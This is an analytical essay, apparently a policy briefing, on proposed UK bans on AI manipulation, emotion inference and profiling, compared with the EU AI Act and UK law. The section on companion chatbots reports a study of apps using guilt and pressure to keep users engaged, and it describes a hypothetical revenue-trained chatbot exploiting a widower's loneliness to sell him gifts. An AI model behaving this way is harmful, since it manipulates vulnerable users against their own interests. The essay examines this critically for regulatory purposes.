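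The European Commission's examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and software that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in financial trouble in poor postcodes. Neither requires hidden messages or false statements, and the toy's reward could be offered openly.

The Commission reads "specific social or economic situation" to include extreme poverty and, in some cases, temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt. It excludes loneliness, reasoning that anyone can be lonely, although exploiting a lonely person may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If the UK wanted to protect the groups in Article 5(1)(b), it would have to add them to the committee's list or interpret "inappropriate use of profiling" broadly enough to include them. The broader interpretation would cover the loan adverts, since the lender selects its targets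 by profiling, but not a toy that treats every child alike.

### What UK law already forbids

Rijo reports that the committee found no equivalent in UK law to its proposed bans. That is true of bans aimed specifically at AI, but UK law already restricts subliminal messages in broadcasting. Section 319 of the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to set standards that keep television and radio free of techniques that exploit the possibility of influencing people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". Ofcom (2019) does this in rule 2.11 of its Broadcasting Code, which forbids broadcasters to use such techniques.

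This rule is much stricter than the EU's in one respect, because Ofcom does not have to prove that a message harmed anyone, or even that it worked. The rule also applies whether a person or an AI system produced the message. Its weakness is that it covers only broadcasters, and so excludes chatbots, games and shopping websites, although other provisions of the Communications Act apply a similar rule to advertising on on-demand services.

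Consumer law applies to those products. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) prohibits unfair commercial practices, replacing regulations from 2008. The law firm Gordons' guide *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025) lists misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices among them. For most of these, the test is whether the practice is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. An aggressive practice can involve undue influence, where a trader exploits a position of power to pressure a customer. If a practice is likely to affect a vulnerable group in particular, the test uses an average member of that group, and people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances.

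Since 6 April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce the rules directly, with fines of up to 10% of a group's global turnover, as Stevens & Bolton's *Unfair trading with consumers* (2025) explains. But the rules protect only consumers dealing with traders, so they would not help a voter whom a political campaign manipulated or a worker whose employer used software to push staff into longer shifts. A ban in an AI Bill would add most protection in cases like these.

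### A companion chatbot that sells

Suppose a widower called Alan, aged 58, spends his evenings talking to a companion chatbot. The app is free, but it sells virtual gifts for the character, and the company has trained the chatbot to maximise revenue. The chatbot learns that Alan buys more when he has just said he feels alone, so it starts telling him at those moments how much closer it would feel if he bought it a £30 ring. In six months he spends £1,400 he had put aside for a new boiler.

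*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found similar behaviour in popular companion apps. When users said goodbye, around two in five replies used guilt, fear of missing out or some other emotional pressure to keep them from leaving. In experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The study measured time and messages rather than purchases, but a company could apply the same pressure to a sale.

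Whether the committee's wording would ban Alan's chatbot depends on what "subliminal" means. In the psychologists' sense, the chatbot does nothing subliminal, because Alan reads every message. If the term includes influence that works in ways people don't understand, the chatbot would probably be banned, since Alan doesn't know that it times its requests. The amount he spent would be irrelevant, and an app that sold him a single £2 gift this way would be just as illegal. The committee's ban on emotional inference might also apply if the software estimates his mood to decide when to ask.

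The EU test is harder to apply. The technique is probably purposefully manipulative, even if nobody at the company planned it. A regulator would then have to show that it changed Alan's behaviour and impaired his judgement, perhaps by comparing his spending with that of similar users who received requests at random times. Losing £1,400 may well be significant harm for someone who now has no heating, but losing £20 almost certainly would not be. Similarly, the European Commission says a companion app that creates emotional dependence can cause significant harm, but the ban does not cover one that is merely engaging.

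Article 5(1)(b) would not protect Alan, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers. It might apply if he were deep in debt, or if the same chatbot were manipulating a 14-year-old boy.

UK consumer law may already protect him better than either ban. He made purchases he probably would not otherwise have made, he could count as vulnerable because he was bereaved and living alone, and the law doesn't require proof of significant harm. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's show of affection amounts to undue influence. His claim would be stronger if the company had misled him about what the character was or what his gifts did.

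### Whether "subliminal" is too narrow

Bermúdez and colleagues argue that the psychologists' definition leaves out most of the AI influence that worries people. They cite Uber, which encouraged drivers to keep working by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. They also describe a 2014 study in which reordering the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing odd. The narrow definition is also awkward to enforce, because people's senses differ and a tired person may miss what they would otherwise notice. A flash that is subliminal for one viewer can therefore be visible to another.

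They propose a broader definition, under which a technique would be subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things: the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The make-up adverts would qualify, because people knew they were looking at an advert but not that it matched their predicted personality. The European Commission's guidelines describe subliminal techniques in almost the same three parts.

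This definition covers much of modern advertising, since few people know how a website chose the advert in front of them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that it covers only methods that predictably leave people unaware, and that the draft AI Act banned such methods only where they distorted behaviour harmfully. The UK committee cannot give the second reply, because its wording has no harm condition. An unconditional ban with this broad definition would make ordinary targeted marketing illegal, which the committee gave no sign of wanting.

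Parliament could define "subliminal" narrowly and ban the technique outright, much as it did for broadcasting, or define it broadly and require proof of harm, as the EU does. A narrow ban would be simpler to obey but would not help Alan, while a broad one could help him only after a regulator had proved each step.

An exception for consent could allow the stop-smoking chatbot under either approach, but consent works badly for hidden messages. A smoker who agrees to receive them can't check their content and wouldn't notice if the company added one about its premium subscription.

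## Emotion inference

The committee's second proposed ban, on "emotional inference", concerns what software works out about people's emotions. It overlaps with the first, which concerns how software influences people, because a company can use an estimate of someone's loneliness to time a sales pitch. But this ban is harder to draft because a chatbot could also use an estimate of someone's despair to offer them a helpline.

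### How the software works

An emotion inference system takes a signal from a person, such as their face, voice or typed words. Infosecurity Magazine also lists gaze, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture. A model trained on thousands of labelled examples then picks the label that best fits the signal, usually with a score, as in "angry, 0.8".

FaceReader 10, a commercial program, finds the face in each frame of a video, maps it with 468 points, and classifies its expression as one of six emotions or "neutral" (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*). Many such programs detect "action units", which are movements of particular facial muscles. According to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the typical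 pattern for sadness combines a raised inner brow, a lowered brow and downturned corners of the lips.

Multimodal AI models, which accept images and sound as well as text, can infer emotions without special training. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) showed such models videos of people speaking and asked how intense the emotion was. The score was an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, if a model gives a 20% probability to an answer of 5, 50% to 6 and 30% to 7, the score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1.

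A score such as "angry, 0.8" means, at best, that human labellers would call about 80% of such faces angry. It doesn't measure how angry the person is or how likely they are to feel angry. The labellers saw only the face, and in many datasets it belonged to an actor following instructions.

### Whether expressions reveal feelings

The main scientific objection is that people don't express a feeling in one consistent way. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotions. People scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, as Barrett explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, and they also scowl when they are concentrating. A program that looked for scowls would therefore miss about three in four angry people, even if it detected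 every scowl.

Facial expressions were weak signs of other emotions as well as anger. The review cited a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

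Barrett and colleagues found that faces carry some information, since most of the expected expressions appeared more often than chance would predict. But the meaning of those expressions depended heavily on the situation. People who read faces well usually know what has just happened and who they are looking at, but a camera above a ticket barrier does not capture that context.

### What recent tests found

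Software can now do very well on posed photographs, but its scores fall sharply on more realistic material. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found that FaceReader 10 correctly labelled 98.7% and 96.2% of the photographs in two sets of people holding intense expressions. On two sets of videos in which actors spoke their lines, it got 36.8% and 14.9% right. The second figure is worse than guessing among the six emotions in that set, so the method may be partly to blame. The researchers joined the clips into one long video, then gave each clip the label the program had assigned most often, so a clip with a brief expression could easily be labelled neutral if the face was neutral for longer. A research model scored 60.5% and 48.7% on the same videos.

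General-purpose models have similar trouble. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 images of faces. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right label 61.55% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Most models recognised over 80% of happy faces but almost none of the contemptuous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23.23%, mainly because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best can do now.

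The weakness with negative emotions matters because an employer or a safety team is usually looking for anger or distress. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found the same tendency in gestures. The best model recognised 85% of positive gestures and 59% of negative ones, while people recognised 76% and 77%.

Licht's test came closest to real life. On recordings of actors, the best model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average human rating, which made them about as reliable as the human raters. On speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, the best correlation was 0.456, so the model's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Removing background noise and movement did not reliably improve the results. On the parliamentary speeches, four of the five models that Licht checked for bias also rated women as more agitated,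 relative to men, than human raters did.

The same scores were more useful for comparing groups. They tended to reproduce the finding that opposition politicians spoke more intensely than government ones, especially after a statistical correction for the models' errors. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in an average, so the scores may be useful in research even though they would be a bad basis for disciplining someone.

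All these tests measure agreement with labels. The researchers never asked the people in the pictures what they felt, and most of those people were acting. A perfect score would show that software labels expressions as well as a panel of observers, but the 2019 review gives good reason to doubt that the observers would know how the people felt.

### Accuracy and intrusion

Inaccuracy is the easier objection to support with evidence, but on its own it would no longer justify a ban once the software worked. Models improve, and a system that combined someone's face with their words, their diary and a year of past behaviour might estimate their mood quite well.

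More accurate software would make the intrusion worse. A woman might learn before a meeting that her father is dying and decide to say nothing. Inaccurate software might unfairly report to her manager that she is bored, but accurate software would reveal her grief and take away her choice about whom to tell. Article 8 of the Convention protects that choice as part of her private life, and she loses it even if her manager is kind about it.

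Prior approval could keep inaccurate software off the market, but it would not prevent the manager's accurate report, because the developer would have no errors to fix. Intrusion is therefore the better argument for a ban, at least where people cannot realistically refuse, as when a boss asks an employee to consent to a camera.

In the summary it published with its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights makes neither argument and does not mention software that estimates emotions.

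### The regulator's warning and the station trials

In *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already warned organisations that emotion analysis was far riskier than using biometric data to identify someone. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said of these technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." This was the regulator's first blanket warning that a technology was ineffective, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for emotional analysis*.

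In a statement quoted in Slaughter and May's *ICO warns immature biometric technologies could discriminate*, Bonner said the ICO was "yet to see" any emotion AI develop in a way that satisfied data protection requirements. Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis* reports that he called the field "pseudoscientific" and that companies could face fines if they ignored the warning.

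The ICO's next steps were milder. Its *Biometrics technologies* lists research on public attitudes from August 2023, including a focus group with 12 people aged 15 to 17. That month the ICO also opened a consultation on draft guidance about biometric data, and the US privacy group EPIC (2023) responded. The final guidance, from February 2024, dealt with systems that identify people, so it did little to settle when an organisation may estimate how someone feels. In a 2025 strategy, the ICO promised to set a high bar for the lawful use of AI that infers emotions from people's bodies or behaviour.

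UK data protection law sets a high bar for emotion inference but does not ban it. The law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when an organisation uses the data to identify someone uniquely. A system that estimates strangers' moods without identifying them may fall outside the stricter rules, although the ordinary duties to be fair, transparent and proportionate still apply if it processes personal data.

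In June 2024 WIRED reported that AI cameras had been trialled over the previous two years at eight stations managed by Network Rail, including London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly. The report drew on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. Some of the cameras sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated passengers' age and sex and could also label them as happy, sad or angry. The documents suggested using the results to measure customer satisfaction and to raise revenue from advertising and shops.

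It is unclear how many of the eight stations used the emotion feature. A company involved in the trials told WIRED that it had stopped the emotion analysis during the tests and had stored no images while the analysis was active. No published evaluation appears to show how often the emotion labels were right. Even if they were accurate, the benefit was small, because a station can survey its passengers to find out whether they are satisfied.

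Transport for London ran a different trial at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. The system used cameras to detect behaviour, such as fare-dodging or someone falling onto the track. The developers had too few examples of aggression to train a detector for it, so the system sent an alert when someone raised their arms. Treating raised arms as a sign of anger comes close to emotion inference, although detecting them is not emotion inference in itself. A UK ban would need to specify whether it covers such systems.

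### The EU's ban

The EU's ban on emotion inference is much narrower. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system to infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". Parliament would have to decide whether to copy each of the ban's three main limits.

One limit of the AI Act's ban is that it covers only workplaces and education. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, and "education" to include every level from nursery to university. Shops, streets, prisons, borders and homes are outside the ban. In those places, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires the organisation using it to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement. The station cameras would therefore have been lawful in principle under this article,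 as long as they analysed passengers and not the staff who also walk past them.

The article also exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission interprets this exemption strictly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exemption to catch thieves. General monitoring of stress at work remains illegal, and so does software that looks for signs of burnout or depression in employees or students, even if an employer calls them health measures.

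The last limit is on the type of data. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban. Biometric data includes a person's face, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of the words they type. Unlike UK data protection law, the Act counts such data as biometric even if it could not identify the person. If the UK copied the EU's ban but kept its own definition, the ban might not cover a heart-rate sensor that could not tell one worker from another.

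The committee's phrase has none of these limits. Rijo quotes the committee as recommending a ban on using AI "for" emotional inference. The word "for" may narrow the ban a little, because someone could argue that the ban covers only systems whose purpose is to infer emotions.

### Two examples

A call centre in Swansea might use software to analyse the pitch, speed and pauses in its staff's speech on every call. If the software rates one agent, Priya, "frustrated, 0.7" on a third of her calls, her manager might cut her bonus. This use is illegal under Article 5(1)(f), even if the scores are right, because the software infers a worker's emotions from her voice for a purpose that is neither medical nor safety-related. The committee's wording would also ban it.

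The bans differ if the software scores only the callers. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track its customers' anger, for example to help staff deal with them, because the customers are not at work. The company could then mark Priya down for having too many angry callers without analysing her voice. That may be just as unfair to her, particularly if she handles complaints, but only the committee's wording would forbid it. That wording would also forbid software that only passed angry callers to more experienced staff.

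In the other example, a university's chatbot answers questions about deadlines and fees. At two in the morning, a student types that he has failed his resits and doesn't see the point any more. The chatbot infers that he is in distress, gives him the number of a crisis line and asks whether he would like someone from the counselling service to call him.

Although a university is an education institution, the EU's ban does not apply here because the system worked from the meaning of his words. If it had drawn the same conclusion from his tone in a voice mode, it would have used biometric data, and the university would have had to rely on the medical or safety exemption. That might have been difficult because the Commission interprets the exemption strictly. Treating text and voice differently is hard to defend, since a typed message can reveal at least as much as a tone of voice.

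The committee's wording would also ban the typed version. On a strict reading, it would ban much of what general-purpose chatbots do, because they routinely respond to signs that a user is upset or confused. A developer could argue that this is incidental to answering questions. That argument would be harder to make for a developer that had deliberately trained its chatbot to recognise despair, so the ban could penalise more careful companies.

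### What a UK ban would need to exempt

Driver monitoring is the easiest case. A camera in a lorry can measure how often and how long the driver's eyes close, and sound an alarm before he falls asleep. The EU AI Act's recitals do not class physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so these systems fall outside its definition of emotion recognition. A UK ban could exclude them too. Researchers can also check measurements of fatigue against observable behaviour, such as reaction times or drifting out of lane, much better than they can check inferences about anger.

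Detecting suicide risk is harder, because the system has to infer something about a person's mind. The potential benefit is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then out of a million users it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about 12% of its alerts would be right.

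Whether that is acceptable depends on how organisations respond to an alert. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. An exemption for suicide prevention should therefore limit the permitted responses, and probably require a trained person to review each alert before anyone takes a serious step.

People may also want to use emotion inference for themselves. Someone with bipolar disorder might use an app that listens for changes in their speech and warns them of an episode, and an autistic person might want help reading faces. The speech app doesn't affect anyone else's privacy if the recordings stay with the user. Help with reading faces does affect other people's privacy, though looking at them does too, and a ban that prevented it could be hard to reconcile with disability rights.

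Research would need an exemption as well. Licht's study used AI to estimate politicians' emotions from video, so the committee's wording, taken literally, would have made the study illegal in the UK. Without such studies, Parliament would have much less evidence on whether the software works or treats men and women differently.

Each added exemption gives companies another opportunity for misuse. A haulage firm could install a fatigue camera for safety and later use the footage to find out which drivers seem resentful. To prevent this, the law could ban organisations from reusing an exempt system's data for any other purpose and limit managers' access to what they need. A fatigue camera, for example, would work just as well if the alarm sounded only in the cab.

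## Profiling of individuals

The profiling that worried the committee mostly estimates what someone will do next, such as commit a crime, or what they may be hiding, such as a second income, whereas emotion inference estimates what they feel now. The committee would ban profiling only when it is "inappropriate", so a UK law would have to separate ordinary risk scoring from the kinds that deserve a ban.

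### How a risk score is made

A developer starts with records of people whose outcomes are known, for example records showing whether each person released from prison in a given year was reconvicted within two years. Statistical software finds the factors associated with reconviction and gives each a weight. The factors typically include age, gender and criminal history, as the criminologist Pamela Ugwudike explains, along with housing, employment, family relationships, drug use and attitudes. People with the most heavily weighted factors get the highest scores.

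Many of these tools use a formula called logistic regression. In a simplified version with invented weights, the software first adds up a person's points:

z = −1 + 0.2 × (previous convictions) − 0.05 × (years of age over 18)

The score is then 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number of points into a probability between 0 and 1. A 28-year-old with two convictions has −1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.1 points and a score of 25%. A 28-year-old with six convictions has −0.3 points and a score of 43%.

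A reconviction score of 43% means that about 43 in every 100 people with a similar record were reconvicted, but it can't show which 43. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a decision about a person must take account of their circumstances, and that statistics alone can't settle criminal liability or a sentence.

### How bias gets in

The formula counts convictions, not offences. If two people break the law equally often, the one the police stop far more will end up with a longer record and a higher score.

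Suppose two neighbourhoods, Eastfield and Westfield, have 1,000 adults each, and 100 adults in each commit an offence every year. The police have always sent 30 officers to Eastfield and 10 to Westfield. If each officer catches 1.5 offenders a year on average, the police arrest 45 people in Eastfield and 15 in Westfield. A program trained on those arrests will estimate the yearly risk of offending at 4.5% for Eastfield residents and 1.5% for Westfield residents, although the true figure in both places is 10%.

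The police then use the scores to divide next year's officers, sending 30 to Eastfield and 10 to Westfield, and again make 45 arrests in Eastfield and 15 in Westfield. An auditor who compared the scores with the arrests would find the program perfectly accurate, and would need some other measure of offending, such as an anonymous survey, to discover the problem.

Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not help much. If 80% of Eastfield's adults are Black and 20% are white, and Westfield is the reverse, the average score is 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 3.9% for Black adults and 2.1% for white adults. The postcode has become a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for a characteristic the developer left out. The charity Prison Reform Trust (2025) warned the committee that removing such characteristics can even make unequal outcomes more likely, and that proxies make those outcomes harder to investigate.

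Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign rests on this argument about heavily policed communities. Unequal scores do not prove bias, however, because neighbourhoods differ in how much crime they have. The distortion should also be smaller for crimes that nearly always come to light, such as murder, than for drug possession, which the police mostly find by searching people. But the distortion can occur without ill will from anyone. In a passage that Open Rights Group quotes, the committee concluded that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination".

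### Prisoners

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, since 2001. Its simplest component estimates the chance of reoffending within one or two years from a person's gender, type of offence, number of previous sanctions, and age at the first sanction and at the current conviction. Other components add staff ratings of matters such as housing, drug misuse and temper control. *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*, an investigation by the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025 and that the database held more than seven million scores. The scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to courses.

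An official evaluation quoted by Statewatch found that OASys predicted reoffending less well for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones. Differences in the groups' risk profiles did not fully explain the gap. This means the scores were worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people within those groups. It does not show that the scores were too high for them. The evaluation did find that OASys overestimated reoffending, but among offenders as a whole.

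The underlying records can also contain errors. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had falsely linked them to gangs, and the Prison Reform Trust has seen staff copy mistakes from one OASys report into the next. A prisoner who wants a lower score may therefore have to correct an entry that nobody can trace to its source.

The prison service also uses a Digital Categorisation Service, which recommends how secure a prison each person needs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Prisoner risk algorithm could program in racism* (2019) analysed the government's evaluation of an early trial with 269 prisoners. The new system raised the risk category of 5 of the 32 non-white prisoners (16%) and 16 of the 230 white prisoners (7%). The Ministry of Justice had concluded there was no indication of discrimination. These numbers are too small to establish whether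 the system discriminates. If two fewer non-white prisoners had gone up a category, the rates would have been 9% and 7%.

A later equality assessment by the prison service found that disparities had grown slightly in the pilot prisons. It concluded that the tool did not appear to have caused the increase, but had not reduced the disparities either. The Prison Reform Trust praised the assessment but pointed out that it left the main question open. Minority ethnic and Muslim men were already over-represented in the higher security categories, possibly because of intelligence reports that they could not effectively challenge. A tool that relies on those reports could reproduce that disparity and still pass a test of whether it had made the disparity worse.

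Another program, the Violence in Prisons Estimator, predicts how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. It uses age, time in custody and the prisoner's record of violence. Its estimates support about 50,000 first decisions on prisoners' security categories and 83,000 reviews a year. The ministry says it has thoroughly evaluated the program for bias, but the Prison Reform Trust complains that the ministry gave no details of the analysis or the results.

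In a press release, the Ministry of Justice argues that predicting risk lets staff supervise dangerous prisoners more closely, which cuts reoffending. The Prison Reform Trust accepts that categorisation software can apply the criteria more consistently than individual officers and makes decisions easier to monitor. The evidence on prisons is mixed. It shows large existing disparities and scores that work less well for some groups, but it does not show how much of the disparity the software causes.

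### Predictive policing

Police forces use software to predict where crime will happen and who will commit it. *Automated Racism*, a 2025 Amnesty International report, found that at least 33 UK forces had used such tools, 32 for predictions about places and 11 for predictions about individuals. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that predictive policing builds the bias of racist policing into an automated system. He did not think better software could fix this, because the police would first have to change their practice to generate fairer data. In response to Amnesty's report, the National Police Chiefs' Council said the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime.

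That reply is more convincing for burglary, which victims report, than for offences that police discover mainly through searches. It also applies only to maps, not to scores for individuals.

Durham Constabulary used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to estimate whether someone in custody would reoffend. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, told the committee that the result influenced whether the force prosecuted people or offered them a rehabilitation programme, and that postcode carried significant weight. Durham said custody officers used the tool as advice and made the decision themselves. The force has since stopped using it.

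The Ministry of Justice has also worked on software to predict who will kill. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that the ministry discussed using data from the Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police. According to Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*, the project reportedly drew on records of mental health, addiction, disability and self-harm, and on people's first contact with the police, whether or not they had been convicted. The ministry said the project was for research only, and ministry sources called it an extension of existing tools such as OASys.

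False alarms would be an even bigger problem here than in detecting suicide risk, because murder is so rare. If 10 people in a group of 100,000 will commit murder, a program that caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about 1,009 people. Fewer than 1 in 100 of them would be a future murderer.

### Benefit claimants and workers

Rijo reports that the committee named benefit fraud detection and predictive policing as current uses of AI in the public sector. Carlo told the committee that a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for reviews of their benefits. The program looked for fraud and error in housing benefit, and officials found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the claims it flagged over three years. A program that is right a third of the time may still do better than picking claims at random. Whether its mistakes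 are acceptable depends largely on how the department treats people during the review. People could lose their homes if officials stop their housing benefit while investigating, which is far more serious than being asked for a payslip.

The department uses another model to look for fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit. Its own analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained in 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for disparities by race, and the released version did not show which nationalities fared worst. The department replied that the model was reasonable and proportionate and that a person always made the final decision.

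The example of workers flagged for discipline "without reasonable cause" is harder to assess because the committee's summary does not name an employer or a program. The nearest well-documented case concerns Uber drivers, some of them British, who lost access to the app after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The case was heard in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The case involved a handful of drivers, so it provides little evidence of how common the practice is or whether it affects some groups more than others.

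Amnesty's position hardened as this evidence accumulated. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that in June Amnesty described these systems as discriminatory and liable to produce misleading results that violate international human rights law. Ruiz had already warned the committee that such systems present a probability as a fact, and that the UK could become a "dumping ground" for technology that neighbouring countries ban.

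### What data protection law allows

UK data protection law permits profiling if the organisation has a legal ground for using the data and treats people fairly. It has stricter rules for significant decisions made entirely by software, such as refusing a loan or a job. Until recently, such a decision was lawful only if it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

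The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions. An organisation can now rely on most of the usual legal grounds, including a company's legitimate interests, so it often no longer needs consent. In return, people have the right to know about a significant automated decision, contest it and have a person intervene, as the AI minister told the committee. The organisation must also let them give their side. The old limits still largely apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

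Suppose a letting agency's software turns down Leila's application for a flat. The agency must tell her about the automated decision and have someone review it if she asks. But if an employee properly considers her score before turning her down, none of these safeguards applies, because the Act covers only decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people have no equivalent right to know about AI that merely assists a human decision. If the employee clicked "reject" on every low score, the safeguards should apply, but Leila would have trouble finding out that the employee had done this.

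The safeguards for automated decisions have a serious gap. Prison staff can override a recommended security category, Durham's officers took the final decision, and the benefits department says its staff also take the final decision. Each body can therefore argue that the safeguards do not apply to it, however much its staff rely on the score.

The special treatment of sensitive data also leaves a gap. Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, told the committee that data protection law does not cover proxies, although using them can be just as discriminatory. The agency would need a much stronger justification to use Leila's ethnicity than to use her postcode. She might have a claim for indirect discrimination under equality law, but she would need evidence of how the software treated other applicants.

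### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

A Dutch court has already found a profiling law incompatible with the right to private life. The law set up System Risk Indication (SyRI), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit and tax fraud. It let them combine records on work, fines, taxes, property, education, debts, benefits and much else. The software compared these records with a risk model and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating. The authorities did not tell people about these reports, and they kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not learn to avoid detection. They used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

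Several civil society groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But it found the law too opaque to strike a fair balance. People could not defend themselves against a report they did not know about, and neither they nor the court could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against people in poorer areas. The government did not appeal.

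The SyRI judgment does not bind British courts and gives only limited support for an outright ban. The court objected to the secrecy and poor safeguards of this particular law, so a more open version might have survived. The case shows that profiling on a national scale can be disproportionate, but the court's reasoning could justify strict conditions instead of a ban.

### The EU's bans on crime prediction and social scoring

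Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The Act's recitals give nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

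This ban would probably not cover most of the UK systems. It concerns individuals, so it generally does not cover crime maps. It also concerns criminal offences, so it may not cover a benefits program that looks for honest mistakes as well as fraud. OASys includes interviews and professional judgement, so it is hard to say that it relies solely on profiling. The Act treats reoffending scores of this mixed type as high-risk rather than forbidden. A program that used people's health records and past contact with the police to predict who would commit murder would be much more likely to break the rule, at least once someone used it outside research.

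The word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid. A police force could add a recent witness report to someone's profile and argue that the profile was no longer the only basis. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how much the report contributed, which an outsider would struggle to establish.

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring by both public bodies and private companies. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

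The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. That is illegal because the data has no apparent connection with fraud. A tax authority may still use software to choose which returns to inspect if the data is relevant, and a bank may score borrowers on their income and past repayments. SyRI might have been illegal under this article because it combined records from so many parts of people's lives. A program that flags warehouse workers for slow packing uses data from the same workplace, so it would be illegal only if the punishment was unjustified or out of proportion.

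### What "inappropriate" could mean

The committee's examples suggest different definitions. Its complaint about prisoners concerns unequal effects, which suggests a ban on discriminatory systems. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* similarly calls for compulsory independent testing of police systems and a ban on those that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Such a ban would target the harm directly, but which systems were banned would depend on the test. For example, the Eastfield program would pass if testers compared its scores only with arrests.

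The complaint about profiling workers is that employers lack "reasonable cause", which suggests a ban on punishing someone because of a score without evidence of what they did. Such a ban would resemble the EU's rule on predicting crime and be fairly easy to explain to employers, but it would change little in organisations where a person already signs off each decision. The committee also seems to have dealt with automated decisions separately, since its report puts them under their own heading, four pages after the one on prohibitions.

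Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, asked the committee for strict prohibitions on law enforcement's use of AI that nobody has evaluated for its effects on human rights. Profiling would then be prohibited until it had passed an evaluation. This is sensible, but very close to the prior approval the committee already proposes for high-risk systems, so it would not need a separate ban.

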